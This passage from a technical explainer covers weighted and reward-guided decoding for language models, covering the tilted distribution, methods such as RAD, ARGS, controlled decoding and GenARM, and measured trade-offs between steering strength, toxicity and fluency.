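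The formula has the same form as DExperts with only an anti-expert, but it compares the prompted model with the same model without the prompt, instead of comparing a base model with a model of toxic comments. Since both runs use the same network, its general tendencies largely cancel. The signal can only amplify the model's existing response to the prompt. If an instruction barely changes the model's predictions, or changes them in the wrong direction, a larger λ exaggerates that weak or wrong effect. Some preferences are also hard to put into a prompt, which Su and colleagues give as a reason to train a classifier from examples.

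*Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that guidance of this kind is not widely used when large language models generate text, and applies the idea in training instead. *SyRuP* (Kim, Kang and Kim, 2026) still uses the contrast during generation. It aims to help chatbots follow their system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator sets before a conversation starts. The method compares the logits under the real system prompt with those under a neutral placeholder, and adds a second signal from a small reward model trained on about 65,000 examples, each with a better and a worse response to the same instructions. Each signal has its own weight, and both apply only to the base model's top candidate tokens. The contrast measures how much the instructions change the model's predictions, and the reward model estimates whether a given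 token complies with them.

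## How does a reward model guide text one token at a time?

SyRuP's reward model scores single tokens, but most reward models score finished texts. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and training adjusts the model until the answer they preferred tends to score higher. In the version that Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024) use in *ARGS*, training maximises

$$\log \sigma\bigl(r(y^+) - r(y^-)\bigr)$$

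where r(y) is the reward of answer y, y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ is the other one, and σ converts the gap between them into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 0.5 and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. Only the gap matters, so the rewards have no natural zero. This does no harm in weighted decoding, where only gaps between scores matter too. The harder problem is timing: the reward arrives after the last token, and the decoder has to choose the first one long before that.

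### The tilted distribution

It helps to forget about tokens for a moment and ask which distribution over whole texts would be best. Let p(y) be the probability that the base model writes the text y. The usual goal is a distribution q with a high average reward that stays close to p:

$$\text{maximise over } q:\quad \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[r(y)] - \frac{1}{\lambda}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$$

This is the trade-off from the soup example, applied to whole texts instead of single words. A large λ means a small penalty for moving away from the base model. Developers who fine-tune chatbots with reinforcement learning commonly use the same objective and write β for 1/λ.

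The solution is the tilted distribution:

$$q^*(y) = \frac{p(y)\, e^{\lambda r(y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y p(y)\, e^{\lambda r(y)}$$

At λ = 2, one extra point of reward multiplies a text's probability, relative to other texts, by e² ≈ 7.4. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, proves that this is the unique best choice using only one fact about the KL divergence, which is that it is never negative and equals zero only for identical distributions. Put the formula for q* into the divergence between q and q*:

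$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, q^*) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_q[r] + \log Z$$

Dividing by λ and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q[r] - \frac{1}{\lambda} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log Z - \frac{1}{\lambda} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, q^*)$$

The left side is the objective. On the right, log Z is the same for every q, and the last term can only lower the total and is zero when q = q*.

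The formula is older than language models. Dymetman traces it through control theory in the 2000s and says that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior belief about what text to write and e^(λr) as the evidence that updates it. On this view, fine-tuning and steered decoding are two ways of approximating the same distribution. Fine-tuning fixes λ in advance, while a decoder can change it for every request.

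Nobody can sample from q* directly. The constant Z is a sum over all possible texts, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁴ texts of just 20 tokens. Z also differs from prompt to prompt. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) explain in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* that even knowing Z would not be enough. A language model writes from left to right, but under q* the probability of the first token depends on the rewards of all the texts that could follow it.

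### The exact next-token rule

There is still an exact rule for choosing one token at a time. Write x for the prefix and xv for the prefix with token v added, and define

$$W(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\bigl[e^{\lambda r(y)} \mid y \text{ begins with } x\bigr]$$

To find W(x), one would let the base model finish the text from x in every possible way, compute e^(λr) for each result and take the average, weighted by how likely each ending is. If we add up q* over all texts that begin with x, the total is p(x)W(x)/Z. The probability of the next token is the total for xv divided by the total for x, so Z cancels:

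$$q^*(v \mid x) = p(v \mid x)\, \frac{W(xv)}{W(x)}$$

The denominator is the same for every candidate. The exact rule therefore multiplies the base model's probability by a value function of the new prefix and rescales. Zhao and colleagues call W the optimal "twist function". In logarithms,

$$\text{score}(v) = \log p(v \mid x) + \lambda V_\lambda(xv), \qquad V_\lambda(x) = \frac{1}{\lambda} \log W(x)$$

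which is weighted decoding with V_λ as the steering signal. So weighted decoding can, in principle, sample exactly from the tilted distribution, at any λ. It needs the right signal, and computing that signal requires the same impossible sum over all the ways a text could go on.

### A or B

A small example shows why later tokens matter when choosing the current one. Suppose a text has two tokens. The first is A or B, and the base model finds them equally likely. The second determines whether the text is acceptable. After A, 10% of the continuations are acceptable, and after B, 90% are. We want to sample from the base model's acceptable texts, keeping their relative probabilities unchanged.

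For a hard requirement like this, the value of a prefix is just h(x), the probability that the base model will end up with an acceptable text. The exact rule, which *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) derives as a case of what probability theorists call Doob's h-transform, is then

$$q^*(v \mid x) = p(v \mid x)\, \frac{h(xv)}{h(x)}$$

Before the first token, h = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5. The probability of A is therefore 0.5 × 0.1/0.5 = 0.1, and the probability of B is 0.9.

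A decoder that only blocks bad tokens when they arise picks A half the time, because neither A nor B is bad in itself. After A, 90% of the probability at the next step lies on forbidden tokens, so the decoder has to choose from the remaining 10%. All the texts it writes are acceptable, but they begin with A five times as often as they should. The exact rule doubles the probability of each acceptable text, whereas blocking multiplies it by 10 after A and by only 1.11 after B. The KL divergence from the base model is 1.20 nats for blocking and 0.69 for the exact rule, so blocking moves further from natural text without any benefit.

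Real text can run into the same dead ends. In *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that may not use words of more than five letters. It writes "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg". The text obeys the rule so far, but completing "mortgage" would break it, and no permitted continuation makes sense. The total probability of the permitted tokens collapses at that point, which reveals the dead end, but only after the text has entered it.

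Software that makes models write valid code or data formats often uses blocking, and much of the recent work on this distortion comes from that area. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example with 17 valid strings that the base model finds equally likely. After conditioning, each should have a probability of 1/17, but token blocking distorts these probabilities because it checks only whether a string is valid so far. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* that blocking may also fail to produce valid text, because a model can keep opening brackets, each of them permitted, until it runs out of space to close them.

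Dang and colleagues get closer to the exact rule by fitting a hidden Markov model, a much simpler kind of language model, to imitate the base model. At least for constraints of a regular enough form, they can calculate the exact probability, under the simpler model, that a prefix will lead to a valid text. They use this probability in place of h. No such calculation exists for most rewards, such as helpfulness.

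Blocking can still be worthwhile, because a distorted sample of valid answers can easily be more useful than an accurate sample that contains invalid ones. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that blocking generally improves answers, in content as well as form, because it removes invalid outputs and moves their probability to valid ones. It extends this claim to a model's reasoning steps only under a further condition on which steps the constraint allows.

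### Average reward or soft value?

Most practical methods do not try to estimate W. They estimate the average reward that the base model would go on to earn from a prefix:

$$V(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[r(y) \mid y \text{ begins with } x]$$

and use it as the steering signal. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, give a justification for this. They set up a separate trade-off at every token. The gain is λ times the rise in average final reward, on the assumption that the base model will write everything after this token, and the cost is the KL divergence of the next-token distribution. The unique solution is

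$$q(v \mid x) \propto p(v \mid x)\, e^{\lambda V(xv)}$$

This looks almost the same as the exact rule, but it takes the average before the exponential instead of after it. Mudgal and colleagues note that their token-level problem is more restrictive than the one for whole texts. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) shows that, in fine-tuning, targets for single tokens combine into the whole-text target only under a special condition, while "soft" values, such as V_λ above, recover that target.

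The A/B example shows how large the difference can be. Acceptable texts get a reward of 1, and all others get 0. The table lists the probability of A under each rule.

| λ | Exact rule | Average-reward rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.315 | 0.310 |
| 2 | 0.195 | 0.168 |
| 5 | 0.105 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.0003 |

With weak steering, the two rules nearly agree. With strong steering, the exact rule brings the probability of A to 10%, which is A's share of the acceptable texts, while the average-reward rule reduces it to almost zero. The average reward underestimates A because it is calculated without steering the second token. After A, the base model fails nine times out of ten, but a model steered at λ = 10 would hardly ever fail. The soft value V_λ(x) accounts for this later steering because, by the same argument that produced the tilted distribution, it is the highest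 achievable total of reward minus KL penalty from x onwards.

At λ = 10 both rules produce acceptable texts almost every time. The exact rule requires 0.69 nats and the average-reward rule 0.80, which is still much better than the 1.20 nats that blocking requires. The soft value also favours prefixes whose eventual reward is uncertain. If one prefix is certain to earn 0.5 and another is equally likely to earn 0 or 1, both average 0.5, but at λ = 10 their soft values are 0.5 and 0.93.

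The average reward is still useful because it is much easier to learn than W. A model trained to minimise its squared error learns to predict an average, and the average reward does not depend on λ, so one scorer works for every steering weight. W is the average of e^(λr), which at a high λ depends on a few rare texts with huge values, and changing λ would require retraining. The average of two rewards added together is also the sum of their averages, which makes it simple to steer towards several goals at once with a separate weight for each.

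### Reward-Augmented Decoding

Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, call their method RAD. They turned GPT-2 Small into a reward model that returns a number between 0 and 1 after every token. For toxicity they trained it on 2 million online comments that people had rated, and for sentiment on millions of product and film reviews. If the full text has the label r̂ and the model predicts r_t after token t, the loss for a text of l tokens is

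$$L = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{l} t\,(r_t - \hat r)^2}{l(l+1)/2}$$

The reward model has to predict the label of the whole text from every prefix, much as in FUDGE. The factor t gives later prefixes more weight, which is reasonable because the first word of a comment reveals little about the rest. In a 20-token text, the last ten prefixes carry 74% of the weight.

At each step of generation, RAD takes the base model's k most likely tokens, appends each to the prefix, obtains the k rewards ρ and samples from

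$$q = \mathrm{softmax}(z + \lambda \rho)$$

where z holds the logits of those k tokens. All other tokens have zero probability.

RAD adds the reward itself, whereas FUDGE and CAIF add the logarithm of a classifier's probability, which can penalise a bad token without limit. RAD's rewards lie between 0 and 1, so they can change the odds between two candidates by at most a factor of e^λ, which limits the damage from a single mistaken score.

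The reward model is one-directional, so its representation of each token doesn't depend on later tokens. Adding a new token leaves the earlier representations unchanged, so RAD can store them and process only the new token. A model that reads in both directions would have to reprocess the whole text for every candidate. For a text of 100 tokens with 20 candidates per token, that would mean processing about 101,000 tokens, compared with 2,000 when the earlier representations are stored.

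RAD's scorer is trained to predict how comments and reviews written by people tend to turn out, whereas the value function in the theory predicts how the base model's own continuations would turn out. These predictions may be close for a model that writes like its training data, but they may differ for a chatbot, which might answer a hostile opening politely where a human commenter would stay hostile.

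### ARGS

Khanov and colleagues skipped the special training. ARGS, short for Alignment as Reward-Guided Search, takes an ordinary reward model for full answers and applies it to unfinished ones:

$$\text{score}(v) = \log p(v \mid x) + \lambda\, r(xv)$$

The method scores the k most likely next tokens this way. The greedy version always takes the token with the highest score, while the other version divides the scores by a temperature and samples. In the main experiments, the base model was LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned on the preferred answers from a public collection of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. The reward model started from the same fine-tuned model and gave the higher score to the answer people preferred in about 75% of the test pairs. Khanov and colleagues set the reward weight λ to 1.5 and k to 10 because these values gave the highest average reward on separate validation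 data. Raising k from 10 to 40 made little difference.

This approach is attractive because good reward models already exist and anyone can plug one in. It has less theoretical support than RAD, because a reward model for full answers isn't trained to predict how an unfinished one will end. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) argue in *GenARM* that this makes the guidance inaccurate.

One could also finish the answer for every candidate token and score the results. The reward model then scores complete answers, the kind of text it was trained on, but the base model has to generate much more text. With 10 candidates at each step and answers of 128 tokens, it generates about 81,000 extra tokens to produce one answer, or 635 times the answer's length. The score of a single ending is also only a rough estimate of a candidate's average reward.

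### Controlled decoding

Mudgal and colleagues do this computation once, during training. They call their scorer for unfinished text a prefix scorer and describe two ways to train it.

One way to train the scorer is to sample complete answers from the base model, score each with the reward model, and train the scorer to predict that score from every prefix of the answer. FUDGE uses the same method with a yes-or-no label instead of a reward. The same prefix can lead to a good ending once and a bad one the next time, so the score of any single answer is noisy, but minimising the squared error moves the prediction towards the average score. Mudgal and colleagues prove that this training converges towards the correct value function under certain regularity conditions, provided that the base model wrote the answers.

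The other way, CD-Q, uses a relation between neighbouring steps. The value of a prefix must equal the average value of the prefixes one token longer:

$$V(x) = \sum_v p(v \mid x)\, V(xv)$$

In the A/B example, 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 gives the starting value of 0.5. For a finished text, V is the reward. CD-Q trains the scorer to make the two sides agree, using texts that have already been collected and scored. Training requires the base model's next-token probabilities, but the base model doesn't have to generate any text. However, the scorer learns partly from its own estimates, which may be wrong early in training.

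At generation time, the prefix scorer returns a value for every possible next token in one run, and the decoder adds λ times these values to the logits. The scorers in the experiments were fine-tuned from PaLM 2-XXS, the small Google model that also served as the base model, so steering takes about two model runs per token, compared with 11 for ARGS at k = 10. Mudgal and colleagues also found that a scorer trained for one base model could steer another without further training. This does not follow from the theory, because a value function describes the continuations of one particular base model, but similar models presumably continue a text in similar ways.

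GenARM arrives at one run per token by another route. Xu and colleagues train a language model π_r whose log-probabilities act as token rewards, so the reward of a full answer is their sum:

$$r(y) = \sum_t \log \pi_r(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

Training uses ordinary preference pairs and makes the sum of log-probabilities under π_r larger for the preferred answer. The decoder then samples each token from p(v | x) π_r(v | x)^λ after rescaling, which has the same form as DExperts without the anti-expert. In one test, a guide with 7 billion parameters steered a base model with 70 billion. Xu and colleagues prove that a sum of log-probabilities can represent any reward, up to a constant for each prompt. But the decoder rescales at every token, while the tilted distribution is rescaled once for the whole text, and training π_r on full answers does not automatically correct for this difference.

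### Computing cost

The amount of extra computation depends mostly on how large the guide is compared with the base model. Deng and Raffel used GPT-2 Small as the guide and estimated how much computation several methods need compared with running the base model alone.

| Method | GPT-2 Large | LLaMA 65B |
|---|---|---|
| GeDi | 1.9 | 1.01 |
| DExperts | 3.0 | 1.02 |
| RAD | 3.4 | 1.03 |
| PPLM | 4.0 | 4.00 |

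Generating text with RAD takes 3.4 times as much computation as running GPT-2 Large alone, but only 3% more than running LLaMA 65B alone. The reward model adds the same amount of computation in both cases, and that amount is small compared with what a 65-billion-parameter model needs. PPLM's relative overhead doesn't shrink with a larger base model, because PPLM runs the base model several times for each token.

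These figures measure computation, not memory. RAD must keep and copy its stored representations for every candidate, which uses graphics processor memory and reduces the number of texts it can generate at once. The percentage is also low only when the reward model is small relative to the base model. If the two are the same size, as in ARGS, the advantage disappears no matter how large they are.

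### Text that does not grow from left to right

These methods all assume that text is generated one token at a time from the beginning, but diffusion language models start with a fixed number of blanks. They predict a distribution over tokens for every blank at once and fill in the positions in any order, often starting with their most confident predictions, so the partial text to be scored has gaps rather than being a complete prefix.

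To steer such a diffusion model, researchers provisionally fill the remaining holes and give the complete draft to a reward model. They then compute the gradient of the reward with respect to the diffusion model's logits, which indicates how a change at each position would affect the reward, and add the resulting guidance vector to the logits. PPLM also uses gradients, but it changes the stored history instead of the logits. Researchers repeat the calculation after each new token, each time running the diffusion model once and doing a forward and backward pass through a reward model that may have 8 billion parameters.

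Filling in several tokens at once would save time, but the model predicts each blank separately. If it is asked to spell out "CPA", the three words it chooses may not belong together as they do in "Certified Public Accountant". Thaker, MacDonald and Vidal (2026) found in *FastGuide* that reward guidance makes this problem worse. They looked at the two tokens the model was most confident about at each step and counted a conflict when filling in one made the other much less likely. Guidance raised the average number of conflicts per prompt from 1.04 to 2.47, and the share of prompts with at least one conflict from 58% to 90%.

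They also found that reusing an old guidance vector does little harm at positions where the model is confident, while reusing old logits noticeably lowers the quality. FastGuide therefore picks the eight positions where the model is most confident, computes the guidance once and fills the positions one at a time, updating the diffusion model's logits after each. To reduce computation, each update covers only a few positions around the latest token and the next one. If the probability of the best token for a position falls below 0.5 after an update, the position stays blank until a later round.

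FastGuide was 2.8 to 4.4 times as fast as guidance that recalculates everything for each token, and its reward was at most 0.75 points lower. It took 0.9 to 1.3 times as long per answer as best-of-4 without guidance. On one mathematics problem, a rival method that filled in several tokens at once gave the right answer without guidance. With guidance, it wrote 5² instead of 8² and reached a wrong result, while FastGuide got the answer right.

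It is less clear how much the guidance itself improved the answers. When the model Dream-7B answered JudgeBench, a set of difficult prompts, the best of four answers had an average reward of 1.52 without guidance, 2.08 with FastGuide and 2.53 with the slow method. A separate judge model rated these answers 3.97, 4.02 and 4.05 on a scale from 1 to 5. With standard errors of about 0.03, FastGuide's 0.05-point advantage over no guidance is too small to be sure of.

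## How much fluency is lost as steering gets stronger?

Weak steering often reduces fluency too little for readers to notice. As λ grows, more fluency is lost, as in the soup example, and eventually the text becomes incoherent. Researchers measure this by generating text from the same prompts at several values of λ and scoring both the attribute and the quality of the writing. The value of λ at which the loss starts to grow differs from task to task, and common measures of fluency sometimes give conflicting results about whether any was lost.

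### Five unrelated keywords

Pascual and colleagues tested Keyword2Text at several steering weights, using it to work five unrelated words into 90 tokens of text. One set of words was "search", "major", "string", "cost" and "village". They gave GPT-2 Large no prompt and ran each setting ten times. They measured perplexity with a smaller model, DistilGPT-2. Repetition is the share of four-token sequences that repeat an earlier one, and it is about 0.6% in a sample of human-written text.

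| Words boosted | λ | Keywords included | Perplexity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.6% | 34.6 | 2.4% |
| Keywords and related words | 5 | 12.2% | 29.8 | 3.3% |
| Keywords and related words | 10 | 72.6% | 44.8 | 8.7% |
| Keywords and related words | 20 | 95.1% | 99.3 | 13.4% |
| Keywords only | 5 | 4.4% | 34.5 | 3.7% |
| Keywords only | 10 | 52.0% | 46.7 | 7.2% |
| Keywords only | 20 | 84.4% | 225.9 | 33.0% |

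At λ = 5, the full method has a lower perplexity than no steering, perhaps because the keywords help keep the text on topic. Raising λ from 5 to 10 adds 60 percentage points of keywords and 15 points of perplexity. Raising it from 10 to 20 adds only about 22 percentage points of keywords but 55 points of perplexity, so each extra percentage point raises perplexity roughly ten times as much as before.

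Boosting only the keywords does worse on every measure at λ = 20, where the bonus multiplies a keyword's odds by about 485 million at each step. At this strength, a third of the four-token sequences are repeats.

With a starting weight of 5, the version of Keyword2Text that raises λ as space runs out included every keyword, with a perplexity of 58.4 and a repetition rate of 3.5%. This was better than a constant weight of 20 on all three measures. Perplexity rose to 109.5 with a starting weight of 15 and to 310.3 with 30. At 30, the standard deviation between runs was larger than the average, so some runs probably had much higher perplexity than others.

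Results from two studies with human readers look more favourable, but both studies used the lowest starting weight, 5. In one, 30 people compared stories built from sets of five keywords. They picked Keyword2Text's stories most often for fluency, consistency, creativity and overall quality. The other stories came from a method that edits a sentence word by word until it contains the keywords, and from a model trained to plan a story before writing it.

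In the other study, GPT-2 continued real news articles from their first 30 words, with or without steering towards each article's keywords. Thirty people rated each set of ten articles on a scale from 1 to 7 without knowing where the articles came from. The steered articles scored about the same as the unsteered ones for fluency and naturalness, and the journalists' originals scored less than 0.6 points higher on every quality.

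This task was easier because the keywords of a single article belong together. The comparison may also have understated how much fluency steering costs. Pascual and colleagues relied partly on beam search here, which tends to produce loops, and 11.5% of the four-token sequences in the unsteered articles were repeats, compared with 1.0% in the steered ones. Steering may have broken up these loops, offsetting the damage it did elsewhere.

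### Toxicity at λ from 10 to 300

Deng and Raffel tested RAD over a much wider range of weights, with k = 20 and k = 50 candidate tokens per step. They took 10,000 harmless sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard test set, and used GPT-2 Large to generate 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each. Perspective, a Google service, scored the toxicity of every continuation from 0 to 1. The toxicity figures below are the highest of the 25 scores for each opening, averaged over all openings. They computed perplexity with GPT-2 XL.

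| λ | Toxicity, k = 20 | Perplexity, k = 20 | Toxicity, k = 50 | Perplexity, k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.265 | 12.5 | 0.267 | 16.9 |
| 50 | 0.183 | 13.1 | 0.183 | 17.6 |
| 100 | 0.148 | 13.7 | 0.146 | 19.0 |
| 200 | 0.114 | 15.9 | 0.112 | 23.6 |
| 300 | 0.099 | 20.0 | 0.099 | 32.8 |

Unsteered text scored 0.384, and a quarter of the openings led to at least one toxic continuation. At λ = 300, one opening in a thousand did. Here too, perplexity rises more for each reduction in toxicity as steering gets stronger. At k = 20, raising λ from 10 to 50 adds about 0.06 points of perplexity for each 0.01 of toxicity removed. Raising it from 200 to 300 adds about 2.7, more than 40 times as much.

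Perplexity in the table also depends heavily on k. At λ = 10, switching from k = 20 to k = 50 hardly changes toxicity but raises perplexity by 4.3 points, more than raising λ from 10 to 200 does at k = 20. A smaller k lowers perplexity with or without steering because it rules out less likely tokens. The benefit of a larger k is more varied wording.

### Comparing methods

Differences in sampling make it hard to rank steering methods by perplexity. At λ = 30 and k = 20, RAD has a toxicity of 0.211 and a perplexity of 12.7, while Deng and Raffel list DExperts at 0.201 and 32.4. An unknown part of the perplexity gap comes from the sampling, because DExperts used nucleus sampling with p = 0.9, which can admit many more than 20 tokens when the model is unsure.

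Even the perplexity of the unsteered model is in doubt. Liu and colleagues, who ran the DExperts comparison, measured 25.45 for GPT-2 Large. In *Quark*, Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) gave 11.31 for the same model, although they credited the figure to Liu and colleagues and copied the perplexities of the steered methods unchanged. Deng and Raffel reused the 11.31. DExperts raises perplexity by 27% if the baseline is 25.45, but nearly triples it if the baseline is 11.31. The perplexity of DExperts when it steers towards positive sentiment also differs between papers, at 45.83 in the original and 25.83 in both later ones. Only the first digit differs, so this is probably a copying error.

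Toxicity scores measured at different times may not be comparable, because Google updates Perspective. When Deng and Raffel rescored the older methods in 2023, most scores fell by about a third. They kept the earlier scores for two methods that fine-tune the model, PPO and Quark, because both used Perspective's scores as the training reward, and training with a newer version would have produced different models. PPO is a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Quark repeatedly samples text, sorts it by reward, and trains the model to write like the best group.

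| Method | Perplexity | Toxicity, earlier Perspective | Toxicity, 2023 Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 Large | 25.45 or 11.31 | 0.527 | 0.384 |
| PPLM | 32.58 | 0.520 | 0.376 |
| GeDi | 60.03 | 0.363 | 0.242 |
| DExperts | 32.41 | 0.314 | 0.201 |
| PPO | 14.27 | 0.218 | – |
| Quark | 12.47 | 0.196 | – |
| RAD, k = 20, λ = 30 | 12.69 | – | 0.211 |

In Deng and Raffel's table, PPO appears slightly more toxic than DExperts, at 0.218 against 0.201. But PPO is much less toxic than DExperts on the earlier version of Perspective, the only version used to score both. RAD has no score on that version, so how it compares with PPO and Quark is unknown.

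The safest baseline for PPLM, GeDi and DExperts is the unsteered model's perplexity of 25.45, because one team measured all four. GeDi, at λ = 30, more than doubles that perplexity. PPLM adds as much perplexity as DExperts but hardly reduces toxicity. DExperts' perplexity rises to 38.2 with small experts and to 52.0 with only an anti-expert.

### Sentiment and larger models

Fluency falls more when steering goes against the way a text is already heading. Deng and Raffel also steered towards positive sentiment from openings that GPT-2 had continued negatively 25 times out of 25. At k = 20, 20% of the continuations were positive at λ = 10, 44% at λ = 30 and 53% at λ = 60, with perplexities of 12.9, 16.7 and 25.1. At λ = 50, perplexity was 21.8, compared with 13.1 at the same weight in the toxicity test. Both rewards run from 0 to 1, so the same weight can reduce fluency by different amounts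 even when the rewards share a scale.

Allowing more candidates (k) had much the same effect as raising the weight (λ). With k = 50 and λ = 30, RAD reached 52% positive with a perplexity of 25.0, almost exactly the same as with k = 20 and λ = 60.

Liu and colleagues varied λ in DExperts from −3.4 to 3.4 for sentiment and from 1.0 to 2.2 for toxicity, using 1,000 openings each time. In both ranges, they found a smooth trade-off between fluency and control. They chose 3.2 for sentiment because further losses of fluency were beginning to bring smaller gains in control.

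One might hope that a better base model would hold up better under strong steering. Deng and Raffel applied RAD with k = 20 to four sizes of LLaMA, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, and repeated the toxicity test. These are the perplexities:

| λ | 7B | 13B | 33B | 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.9 | 11.8 | 10.8 | 10.4 |
| 20 | 13.8 | 12.7 | 11.7 | 11.3 |
| 100 | 15.1 | 13.8 | 12.8 | 12.3 |
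| 200 | 17.4 | 16.2 | 15.1 | 14.6 |
| 500 | 30.0 | 29.8 | 28.6 | 28.6 |

Larger models start out more fluent and keep most of that lead up to λ = 200. At λ = 500, perplexity is between 28 and 30 at every size, so the 65B model has lost more fluency than the 7B model. At that weight, toxicity has dropped from about 0.34 to 0.13 in all four models. The share of distinct two-token sequences has fallen from about 0.8 to 0.7, so the text is less varied. Part of the small rise in perplexity between λ = 0 and λ = 20 may come from the sampling method, because the unsteered runs used nucleus sampling instead of a fixed k.

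The same steering weight had less effect on LLaMA than on GPT-2. Deng and Raffel think this may be because the reward model, a GPT-2, splits words into different tokens than LLaMA does, which can distort its scores. They recommend using a small reward model from the same family as the base model.

### Newer models

Most of the strength sweeps from 2025 and 2026 concern activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations instead of a score to its logits. Those strengths cannot be converted to λ, but fluency also falls as they increase. In *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025), stronger activation steering made models follow instructions, such as to sound sad, more often, but fluency dropped sharply. Making the model pay more attention to the instruction in its prompt achieved the same with little loss of fluency.

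The range of usable steering strengths can be narrow. *Steerable by Design* (2026) reports a test with 100 concepts on a fine-tuned version of Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. Raising the strength from 0.2 to 0.4 increased the score for expressing the concept from 0.50 to 0.82, but lowered a combined score for fluency and following instructions from 1.01 to 0.25. At a strength of 4, the combined score was down to 0.04, while the concept score was still rising.

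How strongly a model can be steered before quality falls also depends on the goal. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-IT to ask different types of question, and quality fell at lower strengths for two of the types than for the others. The paper suggests that the models rarely ask such questions unprompted and so need stronger steering. Fluency also depends on how often the steering is applied. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) steered Gemma 2-2B away from toxicity at a random subset of token positions, and perplexity and repetition both rose steadily with the share of positions steered.

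Mild steering seems to reduce fluency only slightly. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), steering a model towards chosen values raised its average perplexity by 0.2 to 0.3 and lowered its fluency, as rated by GPT-4o, from 4.16 to about 4.0 on a five-point scale. A little steering sometimes improves results. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) steered Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to make it more reliable on common-sense questions and school mathematics. Accuracy rose with steering strength at first, then started to fall at 0.5, the highest setting. There is no general rule for choosing the best strength in advance, and people still find it largely by trial and error, according to *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026).

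*Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a rare recent sweep of λ on logits. Ahmed steered TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, toward the style of *Don Quixote* using counts of which words follow which in the novel. Average perplexity over 20 prompts fell from 43.4 to 21.1 at λ = 0.1, then rose above 1,500 at λ = 0.8. The text matched the novel's style slightly better at λ = 0.1 and worse at higher weights. When the target style was that of news headlines or scientific abstracts, no weight helped. Prompting the model to write in the style of Cervantes worked much better than steering and lowered perplexity to 7.6.

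Ahmed blames the collapse on the word counts, which use only the previous two words as context. The formula may be a larger problem. It adds λ times the logarithm of a word's probability in the novel, but only for words that the counts contain in that context. Because this logarithm is never above zero, the formula penalizes words typical of the novel but not words that never occur in it. At λ = 1, a word with a probability of 0.1 in all the counts has its odds divided by 10. Taken literally, the method steers away from the style it should imitate. Ahmed's results fit this reading. With news headlines, the share of generated tokens that were among the 5,000 most common in the headlines fell from 83% to 45% as λ rose to 0.9. The collapse is therefore weak evidence about how weighted decoding behaves with a sound signal.

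### When readers and perplexity disagree

So far, perplexity has been the main measure of fluency. The PPLM experiments of Dathathri and colleagues show how far it can differ from people's ratings. They steered GPT-2 towards positive or negative sentiment, or towards a topic, and had three annotators rate each text's fluency from 1 to 5. They computed perplexity with a different model, the original GPT.

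| Text | Perplexity | Fluency rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment: unsteered GPT-2 | 42.1 | 3.54 |
| Sentiment: PPLM | 41.8 | 2.79 |
| Sentiment: best of several PPLM samples | 46.6 | 3.29 |
| Positive sentiment: GPT-2 fine-tuned on human preferences | 217.3 | 3.31 |
| Religion: unsteered GPT-2 | 44.0 | 3.66 |
| Religion: PPLM | 36.4 | 3.20 |
| Military: unsteered GPT-2 | 38.7 | 3.61 |
| Military: PPLM | 45.7 | 3.67 |

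In the sentiment test, perplexity stayed the same but the fluency rating fell by 0.75 points, more than four times the standard error with 90 texts per version. The fine-tuned model had five times the perplexity of PPLM, but readers found it clearly more fluent. For religion, steering lowered perplexity but also lowered the rating. For military topics, it raised perplexity without lowering the rating.

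Dathathri and colleagues also tried plain weighted decoding. When they used it to steer sentiment, the text was fluent, with a rating of 3.67 and a perplexity of 31.7, but only 19% of it had the right sentiment, the same as without steering. A method that barely changes the text will keep its fluency, so a fluency score means little without a measure of control.

Perplexity can also exaggerate the loss of fluency. DExperts raised perplexity by 27% in the toxicity test, but people who compared pairs of continuations for Liu and colleagues rated DExperts and unsteered GPT-2 equally fluent. When DExperts steered negative openings toward positive continuations, people rated its text more fluent than GPT-2's.

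Lu and colleagues asked people to compare Quark with its rivals in the same way, with ties allowed. Quark's text was judged more fluent than that of DExperts in 26% of comparisons and less fluent in 21%. Against PPO, it was judged more fluent in 28% and less fluent in 18%. PPO therefore did slightly worse against Quark than DExperts did, although PPO's perplexity was less than half that of DExperts. When the openings came from a collection of story prompts, DExperts did worse than PPO, as expected from their perplexity.

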